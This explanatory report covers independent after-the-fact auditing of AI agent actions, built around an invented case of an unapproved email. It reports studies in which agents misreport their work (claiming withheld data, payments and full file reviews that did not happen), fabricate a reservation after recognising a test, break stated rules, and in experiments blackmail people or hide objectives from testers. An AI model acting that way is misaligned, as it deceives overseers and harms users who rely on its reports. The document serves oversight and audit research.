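# Independent after-the-fact auditing of AI agent actions

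## What does it mean to audit an AI agent after it has acted?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out, often over many steps. Organisations use agents to search files, query databases, send messages and make payments. Auditing an agent after the fact means working out from surviving records what it did, whether the rules in force allowed it, and who is responsible for the result. The audit is independent to the extent that both the auditor and the evidence are outside the control of the agent's owners.

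Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm has a document agent that summarises the papers in a folder and can email them. The firm says that a person approves every email before it goes to an outsider. On 6 March 2026, the agent sends an email with an attachment to a press address outside the firm. The agent's own log contains a confirmation, entered in the agent's chat window under the account of a user called Alvarez. The mail gateway, a server that all the firm's external mail must pass through, has a record of the delivery. The authorization server, which issues and records permissions, has no record of a permission for this email.

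Suppose someone complains the next day. An investigator then has to find out what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. These questions come from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the paper whose email scenario Zhao continues. Nian, Yuan and colleagues judge that nobody can answer them with confidence for most agents now in use.

An auditor can easily confirm that an agent sent an email, because the recipient has it. Whether the firm's rules allowed the email depends on what those rules count as approval, which might be a click in a chat window or a permission on the authorization server. Determining who was responsible is harder still. Nian and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the user through the agent and any add-on skill to the tool and the outside service, possibly with a human approver along the way. Logging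 software tends to record the component that executed the action more reliably than anything earlier in the chain.

### The path of one action

The model in this story never touches the mail system. It receives text and returns text. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The rest is the work of the harness, the software that runs the agent: it calls the model, executes tool calls and usually writes the log. A tool is a function that the harness can run at the model's request, such as reading a folder or sending an email. The organisation that deploys and runs the agent, here the firm, is the operator. The company that serves the model is the provider. An email takes roughly this route:

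1. A user types a request. With it the agent receives authority, for instance to read one folder and to send mail from the firm's account.
2. The harness sends the provider the request, the conversation so far and a description of each tool.
3. The provider returns the model's reply. It contains a tool call, which consists of the name of the email tool and its arguments: a recipient and an attachment.
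4. The harness, or a gateway between it and the mail system, checks the call and lets it through or stops it.
5. The mail system delivers the message.
6. The harness puts the tool's result into a new request to the model, which replies with another tool call or with a final answer.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the model proposes no more calls, so one sentence from a user can set off a long series of actions.

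Controls, which limit or check an agent's behaviour, can sit at three boundaries on this route. The agent boundary is step 1, where an agent receives authority from a person or another agent. An agent that hands work to a second agent crosses the same kind of boundary again. The inference boundary is steps 2 and 3, where a request goes to the model and its reply comes back. The tool-call boundary is steps 4 and 5, where software allows or blocks the proposed call and an allowed call takes effect on another system.

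Delivery has its own step because a tool's result can differ from its effect. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes a sample email function that prints the recipient and the text and returns the status "sent" without sending anything. OpenAI labels the function as a stand-in for developers to replace. If a developer left it in place, the harness would log emails as sent when none had been.

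The same company can also be on both sides of a boundary. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and a single request from the operator may trigger several searches before a reply comes back. The reply lists what ran and what it returned, but the operator's harness does not run these tools. The provider is then the original source of the evidence at both the inference and tool-call boundaries.

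Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to data sources and tools, which Anthropic published in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. A client in the harness fetches a list of tools from a server, the model picks one, and the client forwards the call to the server and collects the result. The protocol's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Since the version of 28 July 2026, each request sent over the web has carried the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can authorise calls without reading the request body. However, the recipient of an email is an argument, and arguments are sent in the body unless the tool's author has marked them for copying into a header. A gateway that reads only headers may therefore detect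 an outgoing email without identifying its recipient.

A typical control at the inference boundary is a filter that screens the request or the reply. Anthropic's interface attaches a stop reason to every reply, and one possible value is "refusal", so the harness can log refused requests.

One control at the tool-call boundary is a gate. Nian and colleagues built one called Aegis, which scans the arguments of each call, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, and records each decision. In their measurements it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with the seconds a model takes to reply. Another control is human confirmation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. The protocol does not require this and leaves the design of the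 interface to developers, so an auditor cannot infer from the use of the protocol that anybody saw the email before it was sent.

The firm in Zhao's case requires a grant at the agent boundary. A grant is a permission that the authorization server issues and records, and it states what the agent may do. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email leaves, and the grant must name the recipient and identify the attachment. The email of 6 March had a confirmation in the chat window, but the server's log contains no grant for it. If the log is complete, the email breached the firm's policy.

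This three-part division is a convenience, and no standards body has adopted it. The closest equivalent is a draft from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software emits. The draft, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still has the status "Development" and gives separate operation names to chatting with a model, executing a tool and invoking an agent. The match is only approximate, because invoking an agent is a narrower event than giving it authority. A companion document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, defines an inference record as a call to a model that generates a response or requests a tool call, which is close to steps 2 and 3 above.

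Other researchers divide an agent's run into smaller units. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do, counts reasoning steps, retrieval calls and memory accesses as separate units, alongside tool calls and delegation. The coarser scheme can miss where a memory came from. If an agent rereads a note it saved a week earlier, the note's text crosses the inference boundary in the next request to the model, but that request may not show who wrote the note or when.

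### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of being able to decide whether the agent followed policy and, if it did not, who is responsible. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make that decision possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from the evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Even an excellent auditor can't do this if the agent's developers left no evidence to examine.

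They break auditability down into five conditions. The record must contain the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them. A log entry showing that an agent called a database is of little use if it omits the query and the data that came back. The record must also show the context of an action. An email that looks routine may be a second attempt, reworded after a policy check blocked the first, and an auditor who sees only the second cannot tell whether the agent was evading the check.

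The third condition concerns the policy. If the policy requires prior approval and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. The remaining conditions are that the record link each action to the chain of people and components behind it, and that the record be protected against undetected changes. Each deployment sets its own thresholds for how much of each is enough, and Nian and colleagues offer no method for choosing them.

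Testing before release provides evidence of what an agent could do, which is different from evidence of what it did. Zhao distinguishes the configuration that exists before a run from the steps recorded during it and the record of the finished run. The document agent's configuration shows that its email tool accepted any recipient, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. The agent could therefore have emailed other people, but the configuration does not establish what happened with any particular email in March.

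A live monitor checks each call as it occurs and may be able to stop it. Nian and colleagues argue that later audits are still needed even with a good monitor, because every outcome of blocking leaves something to explain: why the gate stopped one call, what an allowed call went on to do, or where a human override came from. Monitoring and auditing also complement each other, because a gate that records its decisions leaves far better evidence than an agent that runs without one. The logging has to be in place before the agent acts, since an auditor cannot later add a field that nobody logged.

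Wang and colleagues point out that even a correct final answer does not show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls behind it were justified. For example, the document agent could write a faultless summary using files it should never have opened.

### Who wrote the evidence, and what does it leave out?

An auditor mostly reads logs, which are time-ordered records of events that software writes as it runs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists what the log entry for a single action should link, including the original request, the scope of the permission, the relevant policy, the tool call, the data it touched and the time. Auditors also need to know which versions of the model and the harness were in use, because an operator may have replaced either since the event.

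Several techniques help protect such records. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file or log entry that changes if the content changes. A digital signature is a value computed with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed a record and whether the record has changed since. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can prove which code it is running. The mail gateway in Zhao's case computes a hash of every attachment it delivers. For the email of 6 March, that hash matches the one in the agent's log, so both entries refer to the same file.

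A valid signature does not make an entry true, so an auditor has to ask who wrote each record. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, observe that the evidence behind an audit opinion usually comes from the system under audit, in logs and self-reports that the agent, its provider or its host could alter. An agent's own account of why it acted is even weaker evidence. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a gateway that checks such accounts against facts it obtains from other sources, such as the current policy and a vetted description of the tool. If one of those facts is missing, the gateway may not silently substitute a statement by the model.

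The better remedy is an independent record of the agent's actions, kept by a party or component that the audited party does not control. In Zhao's case, the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each write a log. Other teams in the firm run the server and the gateway, so those two logs are independent of the team that runs the agent, which is enough for the firm's own management. For a client who distrusts the whole firm, none of the three logs is independent, because the firm controls them all.

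The evidence may also be incomplete, even if it is protected against tampering. A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written, and it is complete if it includes every relevant event. A signed log can have integrity and still be incomplete, because the harness may never have recorded some events.

Ghanem and Al-Bander show how easily a sound record can mislead. They cite a verification provider that kept a register of 3,413 public web addresses and set 82 aside because its readings of them may have been partial. Of those readings, 74 were exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the maximum the instrument would accept. A hash of such a reading is correct, and a witness can confirm it, but it may cover only the beginning of the page.

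Some gaps remain however good the logging system is. In the email case, Zhao assumes the auditor has every record and still finds no way to establish the intent behind the confirmation. The agent's log records an event in its chat window at 15:40 under Alvarez's account, but not what the person at the keyboard understood or whether they had opened the attachment.

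## How does auditing an agent differ from auditing a single model?

To audit a language model, an auditor usually asks it new questions and examines its answers. If the answers leave doubt, the auditor can ask more questions to better estimate how the model tends to behave. To investigate the complaint about the email of 6 March, however, the auditor has to establish what happened in one run that is already over, and whose effects are in a mail server and an outsider's inbox.

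Checking only the outcome of an agent's run can miss rule violations. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 30 security-testing tasks in which the only route to the goal broke a stated rule. In one task, an agent with an ordinary analyst's login had to find a code in a helpdesk ticket that it could not open, without changing who owned any ticket. An agent that submitted the code must have reassigned the ticket to itself, but one that submitted nothing might have obeyed the rule or broken it and still failed. A reviewing model read the full records of the runs with no submission, across eight tested models, and flagged 331 violations that the outcome check had missed. Some of these may be false alarms, the only kind of error that a blinded check of the reviewing model's verdicts found.

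### The harness, permissions and memory

An agent's behaviour depends on much besides the model. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in different harnesses on 210 simulated workplace and everyday tasks. They scored how well each agent kept to its permitted tools, with 1 as a perfect score. ChatGPT-5.4 scored 0.62 in a harness called OpenClaw and 0.36 in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, where it took many more actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42 in OpenClaw and 0.65 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. Anyone who tested the two models only in OpenClaw would therefore rank them in the wrong order for customers who use the makers' own harnesses.

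The harness also controls what the model reads before each decision. When a conversation grows too long, many harnesses replace the older turns with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. Suppose a user had told the document agent at the start never to write to outsiders, and the summary omitted that instruction. The model might obey every time in a test that included the instruction. To explain the email, the auditor would need the text that the harness sent to the model at that step.

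Permissions need the same care. Many coding agents read a file of project rules, and Shah and Kathrotia cite another study which found that 84 to 96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the harness. The model could read those rules, but the harness would not have stopped it from breaking them.

For these reasons, Ghanem and Al-Bander's audit protocol starts with an inventory of the agent's identities, tools, credentials and memory, as well as the systems it acts on. The auditor then compares the inventory with outside sources such as the gateway's configuration. The protocol also includes an inventory of any AI agent that helps with the audit.

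### Errors over many steps

An early mistake by an agent can shape everything it does afterwards. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Those turns look harmless to someone who hasn't seen what came before them.

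The same researchers examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The fault that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These percentages are uncertain because a language model did the annotation and no human has checked a sample of it. However, 88 of the runs also had human labels, and in 59% of these the model placed where the fault entered within one step of the step people had marked as decisive. An auditor who starts from the harmful action will often have to work back through most of the run, and a log that covers only the last few steps will rarely be enough.

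In 25 of 58 runs of one system, the provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A simple text search uncovered these cases, which no test of a model would reveal.

### Why a rerun does not reproduce the run

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools called and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Most of these differences were harmless, such as another date format, but a difference in an argument such as an email's recipient could matter. The study used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, at the default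 randomness setting.

A hosted model's outputs can vary between runs even at the lowest randomness setting. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that this happens because providers process requests in batches, and rounding differs with batch size. Its remedy is to record the model's outputs during the original run and report what share of the actions a replay matches. A model on a local machine did replay exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

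In real use, an agent's surroundings also change. The folder may now hold different files, and rerunning the email task could send a second email. A rerun can help show that an agent is prone to an error, but evidence that it made the error on 6 March has to come from records of that day.

### Split records and shared responsibility

In a model audit, most of the evidence comes from one company's model. The evidence of an agent's actions is more scattered: the provider may hold the model calls, the operator the harness log, and an outside service the record of the effect. Nian and colleagues point out that there may be no party with the complete trace. People also copy agents' output into reports and ticketing systems, which don't keep the details of how it was produced. Researchers have not yet settled how several firms with partial traces could reach a joint verdict without handing everything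 to one of them.

Responsibility can be just as scattered. In ten of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. The agents that produced the wrong answer never received the real question, so an auditor who saw only their actions would blame the wrong agents. Liu and colleagues found that teams of agents also break more rules than single agents do. Adherence to tool permissions fell from 0.91 for single agents to 0.64 for teams, and adherence to limits on files and other resources fell from 0.85 to 0.63.

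### Do agents widen the gap between tests and safety claims?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and policy frameworks call for assurances that behavioural tests cannot give. Their central example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one, so more tests of the same kind do not help. They define the audit gap as the difference between the access to a model that a framework's evidence requires and the access that independent verifiers can get. They measure it on a five-level scale of access, whose lowest level is observing the model's outputs. In none of their seven main cases, which include the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, did verifiers have enough access to check every claim.

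They think agents widen this gap because errors compound over long runs, tools give the model more ways to act, it is hard to tell which of several agents caused an outcome, and models may recognise that they are being tested. They do not discuss these features one by one. Much of their evidence is about models that blackmailed people or leaked data in experiments where the models' goals conflicted with their situation.

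The argument is about predicting behaviour from tests, and the four features matter to different degrees when auditing a past action. Compounding errors are a problem for a tester because a short test reveals little about a long run. An auditor has a finished run and does not need to extrapolate, though tracing the error back may be laborious. Similarly, an auditor has to consider only the tool calls the agent made, rather than every call it might make. The difficulty is getting evidence from the systems those calls changed. Attribution among agents is at least as hard after the fact as in a test, since people usually ask who caused an outcome when it is harmful. The agent's ability to recognise a test matters least, because the email was sent in real use.

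Auditing past actions does not close the gap that Seth and Sankarapu describe, because an agent with a spotless history could still have a hidden objective that has not yet affected its actions. But whether a signed-in person approved an email is a question about events, so an auditor with good records can answer it without access to the inside of the model.

### The agent's account and the observed effect

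It is unsafe to rely on an agent's closing message to find out what it did, even though that is the easiest way. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) shows why. In this joint study, the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes gave three agents 12 routine tasks involving sensitive data, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. Nobody attacked the agents. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every agent ten times on every task, for 720 runs in all. A separate model then graded the record of each run against a checklist for correct work and safe handling of data.

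Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs met every item on the checklist, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the environment. When only the environment differed, one agent's rate on the same six tasks was 58.3% in Singapore's set-up and 35.0% in Korea's.

In several runs, what the agent reported did not match what its tools recorded. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, listed them in a message to the customer, and then reported that it had withheld them. Another agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment.

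The flight booking is the most instructive case for an auditor. The agent clicked "Pay" and reported a payment confirmation message, but no tool output contained one, and the browser still showed the payment form. After another click, it claimed to see the reservation, again without checking the page, and entered two flights in a real calendar. An auditor who compared the agent's closing message with the calendar would find that they agreed, because both came from the same unsupported claim. The auditor would instead need to check the booking site's own records.

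Baek and colleagues found such cases by reviewing a tenth of the runs by hand and then searching for more, and they give no overall rate. They also compared the grading model's judgments with people's, and the two agreed on 99.3% of checklist items in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. The agents rarely showed any sign of recognising the simulation. In one flight-booking run, however, an agent that could not open the site made up a reservation because it had correctly concluded that it was in a test environment. An agent that drew the same conclusion in real use would leave false entries in real systems.

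*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how common misreporting is. It asked agents built on 12 recent models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read all at once, and counted a file as covered if the agent read a single distinctive line. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they misled the user by either claiming a full review or not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

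An auditor may want another model to read long logs, but that model can also misjudge an agent's work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that models acting as judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. Even an accurate record of tool calls may not reveal that an agent has overstated its work. Of the false claims examined in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, two tests passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but its database code skipped a required step under some conditions. The log would correctly show that both tests passed, so an auditor would have to examine the code to find the fault.

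### What carries over from model audits

Much of ordinary audit practice still applies. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep behavioural testing as one step of their protocol and also rely on contracts, payment records, conflict-of-interest declarations and a named person who signs the opinion. Tests still help auditors judge whether an error was isolated or recurring. They work best when the task is clear. In Yagubyan's experiments, the arguments of repeated runs scored 0.72 for well-specified tasks and 0.52 for vague ones.

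Techniques for protecting logs and signing software are also older than agents, and Nian and colleagues expect them to transfer. They cite an existing scheme for auditing language models that links its records with hashes. It records steps in a model's lifecycle, such as the start of a training run, so an agent audit would have to add tool calls, retries, approvals and handovers. They also argue that ordinary monitoring dashboards are not enough, because a dashboard may show every prompt and tool name but omit the approvals.

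A model audit may be enough for some systems. Suppose the firm's document agent had no email tool and no memory, and only summarised text that a user pasted in. Its output would affect the outside world only if a person decided to use it. Tests of the model would then cover most of what could go wrong, and a stored copy of the exchange would settle a dispute about a particular summary. A model audit is no longer enough once the firm adds an email tool or lets the agent act without a person reading its output. The rules may not help the firm recognise when this happens, since Seth and Sankarapu found that current frameworks rarely distinguish agents from models that only answer questions.

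| | Model audit | Agent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How does the model tend to respond? | What happened in this run, and did the rules allow it? |
| Object examined | The model and its text | The model, harness, tool definitions, permissions, memory and affected systems |
| Main evidence | Answers to new questions | Surviving records of calls, approvals and effects |
| Repetition | More samples sharpen the estimate | A rerun may differ and may cause new effects |
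| Errors | Usually visible in the answer itself | May enter many steps before the harm |
| Who holds the evidence | Mostly the auditor and the provider | The operator, the provider and outside services |
| Responsibility | Mostly the model's developer | May run through users, approvers and several agents |

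## When can a claim about an agent be checked?

No auditor could confirm or refute an operator's claim that its agent is safe, however good the records are, because the claim does not specify which harms count, which actions it covers or how many mistakes a safe agent may make. A more useful claim would be that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a permission grant that a person had approved. An auditor can list those emails, look for a grant for each one, and say in advance what finding would disprove the claim.

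Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before the check:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

If the firm and the auditor chose the decision rule after reading the logs, they could pick one that the logs happened to satisfy.

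The firm in the email case first claims that "a person approves every external email". This is more specific than "our agent is safe", but it still doesn't specify a policy version, period, record or writer. Zhao rewrites the claim around version 3 of the firm's policy P-7. Under this policy, before an email with an attachment leaves the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf does not count.

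The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it covers only March and leaves out emails without attachments. It also allows a person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient together. A customer who heard the original claim might assume that somebody looked at each email, which P-7 does not require.

### The three verdicts

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in its scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one of those actions broke the policy. It is supported if each action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

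It takes much less evidence to contradict a claim like "every external email the agent sent in March had a grant" than to support it. One email without a grant proves the claim false. The auditor can't confirm it just by finding many emails with grants, because the agent may also have sent one without a grant that nobody recorded. To support the claim, the auditor needs something like a complete March log from a mail gateway that no external email can bypass. Zhao proves, under a simplified model of who writes which records, that the logs of the team running the agent can never be enough to support such a claim.

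When a violation consists of something missing, an auditor can contradict a claim only if the record that should contain the missing item is complete. For example, to conclude that an email had no grant, the auditor must know that the grant log is complete for the period when someone could have issued one. This is still easier to meet than a requirement for a complete record of everything the agent sent.

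An auditable claim can still be undecidable, for instance if a required log is lost. An operator that expects a bad result may prefer an undecidable verdict to a contradicted one. Zhao advises auditors to report a lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, but leaves open whom the uncertainty should count against when a record lacks the needed information.

### What the records must contain

The verdict also depends on how much detail the records hold. Nian and colleagues turn their five conditions for auditability into dimensions that an auditor can measure. Each has a question and at least one metric:

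| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows |
| Policy checkability | Can compliance be decided? | Share of policies that the record is sufficient to decide |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person or component that started them |
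| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Level of protection, from 0 (none) to 3 (signed) |

Each dimension has a second metric that measures what the first one misses. For action recoverability, the second metric is record fidelity, the average share of necessary fields that the log keeps for each recorded action. Suppose the document agent sent ten emails and an auditor needs the recipient, attachment, time and outcome of each. A log that lists all ten but keeps only the time has a coverage of 1 and a fidelity of 0.25, so the auditor can count the emails but cannot tell who they were sent to. A log that describes three emails fully and omits the other seven has a coverage of 0.3 and a fidelity of 1.

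Lifecycle coverage, the share of a run's phases that appear in the record, has a similar problem. At 90% coverage, the missing phases might contain one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also measure how much of the run those phases contained. An auditor still can't tell from either number whether a missing approval phase never happened or wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that software may have to mark the start and end of each phase, and regard this as an open problem.

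The paper's example for responsibility is an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses an outside add-on to fetch sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, the chain is incomplete and the action does not count towards the metric. Partial chains get some credit through the average length of the recovered chains.

Logs can have four levels of integrity, from weakest to strongest: no protection, a log that accepts only additions, entries linked by hashes, and signed entries. Signing a log later does not make up for weak protection at the start, because someone may have altered the log before it was signed.

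Some of these metrics are hard to calculate in a real audit. For example, an auditor who has only the log cannot calculate what share of the agent's actions it contains, because they don't know how many actions the agent took. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all five dimensions on a single deployed system.

#### Why one missing field matters

Policy checkability applies to what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". A policy of this kind is decidable only if the records of the relevant steps preserve every field needed to check it.

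Because every run uses the same log format, one missing field can prevent auditors from checking many policies. Suppose a harness logs every email but not its recipient. An auditor using that log alone could not check a ban on writing to competitors, a rule that each client's papers go only to that client, or a requirement to get approval for outside emails. More entries in the same format would not help, but a gateway log that records recipients would, because *R* includes fields from every available record.

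Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of decidability. The definition is also a little strict. If a complete grant log contains no grant for an email, the auditor can tell that the email broke P-7 without knowing the attachment's hash.

A record can also have every required field and still be insufficient for checking a claim. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) tested a format for recording decisions on 164 faulty variants of three invented records, each variant with a single defect. An automatic check against the format rejected every variant that lacked a required property and accepted all the others, including one in which the claim, the rule and the scope were empty. A well-formed false record also passes the stricter checks that Brandes devised, because no check on the record alone can establish that it is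 true.

### The email case in five evidence states

Zhao works through the March claim with five sets of evidence. The records are example logs from the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway, written for teaching rather than produced by running an agent.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which consists of its list of tools and its approval settings. These show what the agent could do, but not whether it sent anything in March or whether the approval step worked, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim is true.

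In **State B**, three records agree. On 4 March, the agent logs an email under the reference tx-19 and names a grant. The server's log shows that the user Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later and computed a matching hash. This email complied with P-7, and the finding does not depend on the agent's log alone. To support the claim about the whole month, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

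In **State C**, the chat window has a confirmation but the server has no grant. The email of 6 March to the press address, tx-23, is in this state. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, it contradicts the March claim, but only by showing that there was no grant. Alvarez may well have meant to send the email, but P-7 requires a grant, and a click in the agent's own interface is not one.

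**State D: a lost log.** The agent's log entry for another email, tx-31, lists no grant. It also lacks a correlation identifier, which would let the auditor match it with entries in other logs. The server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. No surviving record contains a grant, but the lost log may have contained one. The verdict is therefore undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake.

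In State E, the agent's log is signed, its entries are linked by hashes, and all the checks succeed. The log contains three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its harness does not log, or the harness may have dropped the entry. A person may also have used the same account, in which case the email is outside the claim. The server has no grant matching the fourth email, so the verdict depends on who sent it. The verdict stays undecidable until another record, such as a gateway identifier for the program that sent the email, shows who sent it.

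State C alone contradicts the March claim, whatever the auditor decides about the other emails. Each undecidable case is still useful because it shows the firm something to fix. The firm could log the correlation identifier with every email and have the gateway record which program sent it. If the gateway had also checked for a grant before delivery, it could have stopped tx-23.

Zhao has not tested how well auditors would do with this method. In the proposed test, researchers would plant known violations in complete records, delete fields or whole logs, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict. They would also count correct answers of "undecidable" and false accusations.

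### Six common claims

Zhao applies the same approach to six claims that operators often make. In shortened form:

| Claim | What would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | The versions of the model, tool definitions and controls in the run record match those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
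| "Every external action is logged." | The agent's log and an independent record match in both directions, including arguments such as recipients | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | A user-approved grant covers each action and its arguments, and was valid at the time | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
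| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy version in force, checked against the action and approval records above | Rules that turn on meaning |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and hashes match keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, and a record the agent does not write confirms completeness | Whether the log is truly tamper-proof, and events that no second record covers |
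| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | A named version, results for each data source against a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

Current guidance does not always require the fields these checks need. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft on managing the identities of AI agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested but omit the action's arguments, such as the recipient. A firm could therefore log every field on the minimum list and still be unable to show from that log that it had followed P-7.

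The last claim in the table concerns over-privilege, which means giving an agent more permissions than its task needs. Zhao illustrates it with a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A detector built from five security rules had an overall F1 score of 0.654, where F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The detector's scores on individual sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, so the overall score is a poor guide to its performance on any one of them. On one source, a rule that used only the order in which the configuration listed things scored a perfect 1. A high score on that source reflects how the researchers built the dataset and is poor evidence that a detector would work elsewhere.

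### What no record settles

Some questions remain open even when every log is intact. A permission grant is better evidence of approval than a click in the chat window, but neither shows what the approver intended or understood. A record of how long the request was on screen might help, but it would still be indirect evidence.

Asking for more approvals may not solve this, because people who have to confirm every action may start to click without thinking. This is one reason Zhao prefers grants that cover a limited batch of actions, which an auditor can check just as well as individual approvals.

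An audit also cannot determine whether the firm broke the law or who should pay for the damage, though a verdict that the email broke P-7 may matter in a legal dispute.

When a rule depends on what a text means, auditors can disagree about whether the agent broke it, even with complete records. Suppose the firm's policy forbids the agent to disclose anything that could identify a client. Two auditors who read the full text of the same email might disagree about whether a job title and a town are enough to identify someone. Nian and colleagues exclude such rules from their framework and consider it an open question which of them a program could check from the records.

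A firm can sometimes use a structural rule as a substitute for the rule it cares about. One proposed substitute forbids any external network call after the agent has accessed a certain class of data, unless a sanitising step comes in between. Logs can show whether that step ran, but not whether it removed everything that could identify the client, so an agent could comply with the substitute and still break the original rule.

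### Comparison with assurance standards

Zhao adapts the definition of an auditable claim from the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Before accepting such work, a practitioner must establish that the criteria are suitable and expect to be able to obtain the necessary evidence. Suitable criteria allow different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results. Under the standard, vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify, so a practitioner would have good reason to decline to certify that "our agent is safe".

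ISAE 3000 also permits a practitioner to examine one aspect of a subject when the available criteria fit only that aspect. Zhao similarly narrows the claim from all external emails to those with attachments in March. However, the IAASB considers specially designed criteria unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report. A firm that passed a check of the narrow claim and then advertised that "a person approves every external email" would similarly mislead its customers. Zhao advises operators to publish the claim in its auditable form.

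The distinction between whether recorded events happened and whether all events that happened were recorded comes from financial auditing, where the main standard on assessing risks is the IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (2019). Singapore's version, the ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), calls the first property occurrence and the second completeness. In the email case, an auditor tests occurrence by looking for each entry of the agent's log in the gateway's log, and completeness by looking for each entry of the gateway's log in the agent's.

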